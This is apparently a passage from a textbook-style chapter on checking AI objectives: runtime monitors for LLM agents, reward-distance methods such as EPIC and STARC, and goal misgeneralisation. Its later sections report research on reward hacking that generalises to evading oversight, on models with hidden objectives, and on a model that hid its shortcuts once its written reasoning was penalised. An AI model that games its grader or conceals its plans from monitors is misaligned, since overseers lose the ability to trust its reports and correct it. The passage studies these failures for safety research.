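Bayat and colleagues therefore use fixed rules to translate the formula back into English and ask the user to confirm it. This should catch many mistakes, but might not catch the one in the owner's first attempt. She would read something like "the robot is not on the wet floor until the light is off", which sounds right but doesn't indicate that the light has to go off.

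### Checking language-model agents against formulas

The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) reports that temporal logic has become the dominant language for specifying what language-model agents must and must not do. Model checking is difficult for these agents because nobody has an accurate model of how a language model will respond in every situation. *SoK* (2026) says that checking an entire system that contains a language model is currently impractical, and recommends *runtime verification*, in which a program compares the system's actual behaviour with a formula.

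One such tool, TemporalGuard, treats a conversation as a trajectory. It converts messages into propositions and checks them against formulas about the past. The delivery rule would become "whenever the robot is on the wet floor, the light is off or has been off before", and a similar rule for an office assistant might be "never send a payment unless the user has approved it". Applying the payment rule requires deciding whether a reply like "sounds fine, I suppose" counts as approval, just as applying the delivery rule requires detecting a wet floor.

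Kekatos, Basagiannis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, apply a richer temporal logic to records of agents' tool use. Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents*, split each clause of a written policy into conditions on place, time and text, and check them separately. They show that a temporal formula cannot always express the conditions on place. Checking whether a file is in a permitted location may require following a chain of folders and servers of any length, and that chain can change while the agent is working.

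A monitor can detect a forbidden payment as soon as it happens, but it can never establish from a finite log that an agent has broken a promise to do something "eventually". Such duties therefore need deadlines. *SoK* also points out that the basic logic of past events cannot directly express a limit on a rate, such as at most 5% false alarms over a moving time window. Rate limits need either a logic that can count or a constraint on average cost.

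## Checking whether a system does what its objective was meant to say

A monitor can show that the delivery robot obeyed a formula today. The owner also wants to know whether it was the right formula and whether the robot will obey it in the next building. Checking a system therefore involves three questions:

- *Specification*: does the written objective rank behaviour as its author would?
- *Performance*: does the system's behaviour score well on the written objective?
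- *Generalisation*: does the trained system keep pursuing that objective in situations it didn't meet in training?

Suppose the owner finds wet wheel marks in the corridor. If she left the wet floor out of the reward, the robot is doing what she wrote, and she has to change the reward. If the reward includes a penalty of 5 and the robot crosses anyway, training failed, and more training may help. The robot may also have learned to follow yellow lines because one marked the dry route in the building where it trained. In that case, both the reward and the training looked fine until the robot reached a building where the yellow line crosses a wet floor.

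Good behaviour is just as ambiguous as evidence about the reward, because a robot whose reward ignores wet floors will still stay dry wherever the dry route happens to be shorter. Reading the reward helps in simple cases. In the study by Rani and colleagues, people without training could usually match a reward to the right video.

### What each format lets a checker test

An average return has no passing mark. With a penalty of 5 for each crossing, a robot that always takes the dry route averages 2, the best possible score. In a building where the dry route takes only 5 steps, the best possible score is 5, and a robot that averages 2 is wasting three steps per trip. To judge a score of 2, the owner has to compare it with something, such as the human couriers' 1.95 or the best possible score, which someone has to calculate. Very different behaviour can also produce the same average. A robot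 also averages 2 if it stays in the depot on nine trips out of ten, for a return of 0, and uses the door-sensor trick on the tenth, for a return of 20.

A cost limit does have a passing mark, which is a large part of the case for stating one. Suppose the owner wants to show that the robot crosses the wet floor on fewer than 1% of trips. If the true rate were 1%, the chance of n trips in a row without a crossing would be 0.99ⁿ. She needs this chance to be at most 5%:

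0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1.

After 299 clean trips, she can claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%, because a robot with a rate of 1% or more would pass this test at most 5% of the time. This is different from a 95% chance that this particular robot is safe, which would also depend on how common safe robots are. If one crossing occurs, she needs 473 trips in total to make the same claim. The number of clean trips needed is roughly 3 divided by the limit, so a limit of one in a million requires about 3 million.

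A robot that only just complies will usually fail the test. One that crosses on exactly 1% of trips has only a 5% chance of passing, compared with 22% for one that crosses on 0.5% of trips and 74% for one that crosses on 0.1%. Constrained training tends to use up the whole allowance, so the owner should train the robot to a much stricter limit than the one she wants to demonstrate. She also can't keep retesting the same robot until it passes, because a robot at the 1% limit has about a 40% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts.

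The calculation assumes that the trips are independent and that later trips will resemble the tested ones. Suppose the robot crosses only when something blocks the dry route, and nothing blocked it during the test. All 299 test trips would then be clean. If building work later blocks the route on 10% of trips, the robot will cross on those trips, and the earlier test is no evidence against this. Another thousand trips under the old conditions wouldn't help. The owner would need enough trips with the route blocked, or a separate argument about what the robot does then.

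Counting events also works better than averaging damage. A robot that causes €10,000 of damage once in 5,000 trips averages €2 per trip, twice the limit of €1 used earlier, but it has a 94% chance of completing 299 trips without any damage.

With a trajectory prior, a program can also calculate how likely each logged trip was under the base policy and flag the unusual ones. The door-sensor trick, with a probability of 0.001, would stand out among the dry deliveries. But the prior gives only relative likelihoods, so if the couriers prop open a fire door on 30% of trips, the check won't flag a robot that does the same. It can also flag good behaviour, such as a new short cut. For a language model, any one long answer is extremely unlikely, so a low probability alone is weak evidence of a problem.

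Whether a record is good depends on how the owner uses the prior. If it's a preference prior, and she wants 5% of deliveries to take the wet route, then 299 dry trips with no wet ones are strong evidence that the robot has failed. A robot that matched her target would produce such a record about twice in ten million tests. If she instead set a cost limit of 1%, the same record would be evidence that the robot meets it.

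Temporal formulas allow the strongest check because a model checker can prove that a property holds, but the proof is only as reliable as the model of the building. For all of these formats, testing the log checks the system's performance, but the owner could still have chosen the wrong event to count, the wrong couriers to imitate or the wrong formula.

### Comparing reward functions without training a policy

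Researchers usually check a learned reward by training a policy on it and watching what the policy does. In *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) point out that the policy may behave badly only because training failed, and that errors in the reward may go unnoticed if they don't matter in the test environment.

Suppose the owner values a dry delivery at 2, a wet delivery at 1 and no delivery at 0. A learned reward gives 2 for a dry delivery, 1 for no delivery and 0 for a wet one. In the test building, the best policy under either reward makes dry deliveries. When construction closes the dry route, the best policy under the learned reward leaves the parcel in the depot, which is the owner's least preferred outcome.

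Gleave and colleagues therefore compare the reward functions themselves. Their method, *Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison* (EPIC), first removes any potential-based shaping by replacing each reward R with

C(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)],

where the program draws the states S and S′ and the action A independently at random. If shaping raises the reward for entering a state, it lowers the average reward for leaving that state, and the two changes cancel in this formula. EPIC then calculates the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards over a sample of transitions. The distance between them is

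√((1 − ρ)/2),

which is 0 for perfectly correlated rewards, about 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for exact opposites. If the robot receives its reward on reaching one of the three outcomes, and the sample contains each outcome equally often, the owner's reward and the learned one have a correlation of 0.5 and a distance of 0.5. The comparison reveals a difference that the test building hid.

EPIC treats two rewards as equivalent if they differ only by shaping and multiplication by a positive number. Such rewards have the same best policies in every environment with the same states, actions and discount factor. This makes EPIC useful when the system will run in a new environment.

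EPIC also ignores a constant added to every transition, as *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) notes. This is harmless in the endless tasks that the theory assumes, but not in the delivery task, which ends. If the sample contains only steps taken before delivery, EPIC computes a distance of zero between the original reward and the version with 2 added to every step, although they rank the routes in opposite orders. To detect the change, the designer has to include the finished state, where the reward stays at 0, in the sample.

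Gleave and colleagues prove that a small EPIC distance limits how much true return a system can lose by optimising the wrong reward. The limit is

16K × (size of the true reward) × (EPIC distance) / (1 − γ),

where K depends on how well the sample covers the transitions that the best policies make. With 100 states, 4 actions and a uniform sample, K could be as high as 40,000, and the limit would then be useless unless the distance was minute.

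Their experiments are more encouraging. In one, a simulated object had to move around a wall to reach a goal. The table compares several rewards with the true one, using samples from random movement, an expert and a mixture of both. The last column gives the true return of a policy trained on each reward, and values closer to zero are better.

| Reward | Distance, random | Distance, expert | Distance, mixture | True return |
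|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | −5.2 |
| Learned from comparisons | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.06 | −5.6 |
| Inferred from demonstrations | 0.78 | 0.93 | 0.89 | −30.7 |
| "Mirage" | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.40 | −30.4 |

The researchers designed the "Mirage" reward to defeat such methods. It matches the true reward except near one spot behind the wall, where the reward is higher than at the goal. Random movement rarely reaches that spot and the expert almost never does, so Mirage looks nearly perfect on both samples, but a policy trained on it performs terribly. The mixture reveals the problem because it often gets round the wall and then wanders.

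The reward inferred from demonstrations shows why watching one policy isn't enough to check a reward. The learning method trained a policy alongside the inferred reward, and that policy's true return was −5.1, about the same as that of a policy trained on the true reward. A new policy trained from scratch on the inferred reward had a true return of −30.7. The inferred reward was apparently reasonable along the first policy's path but not elsewhere.

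Because EPIC is independent of the environment, its adjustment step evaluates a learned reward on transitions unlike anything in the reward's training data, including impossible ones. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) argues that the reward's values for these transitions are inaccurate.

### What STARC guarantees

Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, wanted a distance that is zero exactly when two rewards put all policies in the same order in a given environment. Standardised Reward Comparison (STARC) covers a family of such distances. One version first replaces each reward with

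c(s, a, s′) = E[R(s, a, S′) − V(s) + γV(S′)],

where S′ is the next state, with its true probabilities, and V is the expected return from each state under any fixed policy. This removes both shaping and the redistribution of reward among an action's possible outcomes. The method then rescales the results to a standard size and measures how far apart they are.

The guarantee concerns any change that the stated reward R₂ would approve of. If policy π₂ scores at least as well as π₁ under R₂, then switching from π₁ to π₂ costs at most

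J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≤ U × (highest J₁ − lowest J₁) × distance,

where J₁ is the expected return under the true reward and U is a constant for that environment and version of STARC. If U were 2 and the distance 0.05, no such change could lose more than 10% of the range between the best and worst policies. There is also a lower limit of the same form, so a large distance means that some change approved by R₂ does serious harm. Skalse and colleagues prove that EPIC provides neither. Its limit compares the loss with the size of the numbers in the reward, which can be huge even if all policies earn almost the same return.

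STARC and EPIC treat the lift in the delivery building differently. The lift works half the time, for a return of 8, and jams half the time, for a return of −20. A designer could replace both numbers with their average, −6, without changing how the robot ranks its policies, so STARC treats the two rewards as identical, while EPIC does not. If a mechanic repairs the lift so that it works 90% of the time, the original numbers average 5.2, which makes the lift better than the dry route, but the replacement still gives −6. The two rewards are therefore equivalent before the repair, as STARC treats them, but the difference that EPIC detects matters after it.

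Skalse and colleagues tested 223 distances on 49,152 pairs of reward functions in small random environments. The correlation between distance and actual loss was 0.78 for EPIC and 0.86 for the matching version of STARC. Using a different measure of size raised the STARC correlation to 0.87. In large environments, a program has to estimate the distance from samples, and the estimate can be far off. For a simulated robot arm, a shaped copy of the true reward had a real distance of 0 but an estimated distance of 0.90. The estimates for a slightly wrong reward, a random one and the exact opposite were 1.26, 1.38 and 1.71. The estimates ranked all four rewards correctly, but nobody could have concluded from 0.90 that the shaped copy was correct. The guarantee applies to the exact distance, so it gives little assurance in practice.

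Both methods also need a true reward for comparison, which designers don't have outside benchmarks. Gleave and colleagues suggest comparing reward models trained by different methods and trusting those that form large clusters. This can expose errors particular to one method, but models trained on the judgements of the same hurried annotators may all share the same mistakes.

### Auditing rewards against human judgement

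A designer without a true reward can still ask people which behaviour they prefer. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) proposes the *Trajectory Alignment Coefficient*, which scores a reward function by how well it reproduces a person's ranking of trajectories, even if the person hasn't ranked all of them. A score of 1 means complete agreement and −1 means complete disagreement.

*The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) gives the formula for a set of pairs as

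(P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y)),

where P is the number of pairs on which the reward and the person agree, Q the number on which they disagree, X the number that only the reward ties and Y the number that only the person ties. If the owner ranks ten pairs of deliveries, and the reward agrees on seven, reverses two and ties one, the score is 5/√90, or 0.53.

The coefficient evaluates the reward and the discount factor together, so it can detect a mismatch that a designer would miss by looking only at the reward numbers. At a discount factor of 0.9, the original delivery reward no longer matches the owner's preferences, because staying in the depot scores better than the dry route.

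A high score still depends on which pairs are chosen, just as EPIC depends on its sample. The coefficient also counts every reversal equally, so ranking two nearly identical trips in the wrong order lowers the score as much as preferring a flooded corridor to a dry one.

Learned reward models need further checks because nobody can read their rules. One approach is to search for inputs that should score badly but don't. Zhao and colleagues used it in 2025 to show that some judge models accept a lone colon as an answer. Another is to have experts recheck a sample of scores. Pandit and colleagues did this the same year and found that the cost model from Safe RLHF had rejected hundreds of harmless answers.

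In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) used ten openly available reward models to score every possible single-token answer (a word or word fragment) to questions about values. Models trained for similar purposes gave substantially different scores. The scores also shifted with the framing of the question, and the models overvalued common words. These models usually score much longer texts, so the study can't show how much these faults affect a chatbot. But it shows that developers can't treat reward models as interchangeable, even when each does well on the usual tests.

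### Reward and the goal that training produces

All of these methods examine the objective, but a trained system might not have that objective. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), the AI safety researcher Alex Turner argues that people often misunderstand what a reward does. During training, a program runs the policy, calculates the reward and adjusts the network to make well-rewarded actions more likely. The network need not contain any representation of the reward or any goal of obtaining it. Which goal the system acquires, if any, depends on which of its computations happened to lead to reward during training.

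The delivery robot's reward exists only in the training program. After training, the robot turns camera images into movements and nobody calculates a reward. It may have learned to deliver parcels, to follow yellow lines or to go wherever the floor looks matt, and each of these could have earned the same reward in training. Similarly, people sometimes avoid what would reward them. Someone may refuse an addictive drug because they know how rewarding it would be.

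*Goal misgeneralisation* occurs when a system remains capable in new situations but pursues a different goal from the one its designers rewarded. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) demonstrated it in CoinRun, a platform game. They rewarded agents for reaching a coin, which was always at the end of the level during training. When the researchers moved the coin, the agents often ran skilfully past it to the end of the level. Checking the specification or testing under the training conditions would not have revealed the problem, because the reward was correct and the agents had scored well on it. Placing the coin at random in a small share of the training levels made the mistake less common.

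Reward still matters under Turner's argument, because training favours policies that earn more of it. The reward hacking described in earlier sections came from systems that earned reward in ways their designers didn't intend. The argument doesn't apply in the same way to systems that use the reward while they work. For example, a program that picks the highest-scoring of several answers optimises the scores directly, so errors in the scores can change its choice.

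A more troubling reply is that a capable model might learn to seek reward after all. If it understands that its work is graded, aiming for a high grade earns reward in every training task, including those where the grader is wrong. In training, such a *reward seeker* would be hard to distinguish from a model that aims to do the task itself, but it might behave very differently once it believed that nobody was grading it.

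Apollo Research and OpenAI devised a test of whether reinforcement learning is turning a model into a reward seeker. They take copies of the model from several points in its reinforcement learning and train each one on invented documents that describe what would satisfy its grader and what would satisfy some other authority, such as users or the law. If the model is becoming a reward seeker, later copies should follow the grader's preferences more. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) describes this test and tries to replicate it on Olmo 3, an open model trained partly on answers that a program can check. The replication did not find the effect that the original study had reported. A single replication on a different model doesn't refute the original, but it suggests that reinforcement learning doesn't always produce reward seekers.

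Reward hacking can also generalise without reinforcement learning. In *supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises*, researchers trained models on examples of reward hacking that did only minor harm. Successful hacking on tasks where it did serious harm rose from 28% to 78%. When models were trained only on tasks without oversight, the rate of hacking that required evading oversight rose from 23% to 50%. The tasks were synthetic and similar in structure, which probably made generalisation easier. GPT-4.1 generalised more than the smaller GPT-4.1-mini, so greater capability may not solve the problem.

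It is therefore unsafe to infer a system's goal from its reward, or to assume that the reward had no effect on the system. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. Developers could use such measurements to change those pressures rather than only penalising the trait when they see it.

Testers can also look for a learned goal directly, by creating situations in which the possible goals would lead to different actions. For the delivery robot, this means painting a yellow line across a wet floor. The hard part is thinking of such a test. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, tested whether auditors could discover a goal that nobody had described to them. They taught a language model about faults in reward models and then trained it to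 exploit some of them. The model also exploited other faults that it had only read about, so it had apparently learned the general goal of getting high scores from reward models. Three of four teams discovered this goal after examining the training data, probing the model's behaviour and analysing its internal activity. The fourth team did not discover it. Like most outside auditors, it could only send the model messages and read its replies.

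### When the written reasoning stops being evidence

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of cheating, such as an explicit plan to pass a test without solving the problem. This evidence is reliable only if training does not encourage the model to hide such plans.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a shortcut penalty to a model's written reasoning. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, while the share of its shortcuts that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

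In *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, Cheng (2026) quotes further details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and not part of any production model. The 61% refers to words and phrases associated with hacking, while features of the model's solutions associated with hacking became 26% more common. Someone who checked only the reasoning would have seen a large improvement even though the behaviour got worse.

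If hacking rose by 26%, there were 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start. The number of silent hacks would have risen from about 11 to 46, while the number the model mentioned would have fallen only from 89 to 80. The wording fell much further, so the model may also have written less about each hack.

Google compared this run with a similar one in which it had hidden the reasoning. Hacking-related wording stayed roughly constant in that second run, which suggests that the penalty caused the fall. In the loan experiment by Farquhar and colleagues, the model concealed its use of nationality with or without a penalty, so Google's comparison is better evidence that penalizing the text can make a model less open.

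Google cites the result as an example of why it doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning. That policy preserves evidence of hacking, but the evidence is still incomplete. Even at the start of the run, the model didn't mention about one hack in nine, and that counts only the hacks Google could identify by other means. Developers therefore also need checks that don't rely on the model's own account, such as the test in the loan experiment that changed only the applicant's nationality.
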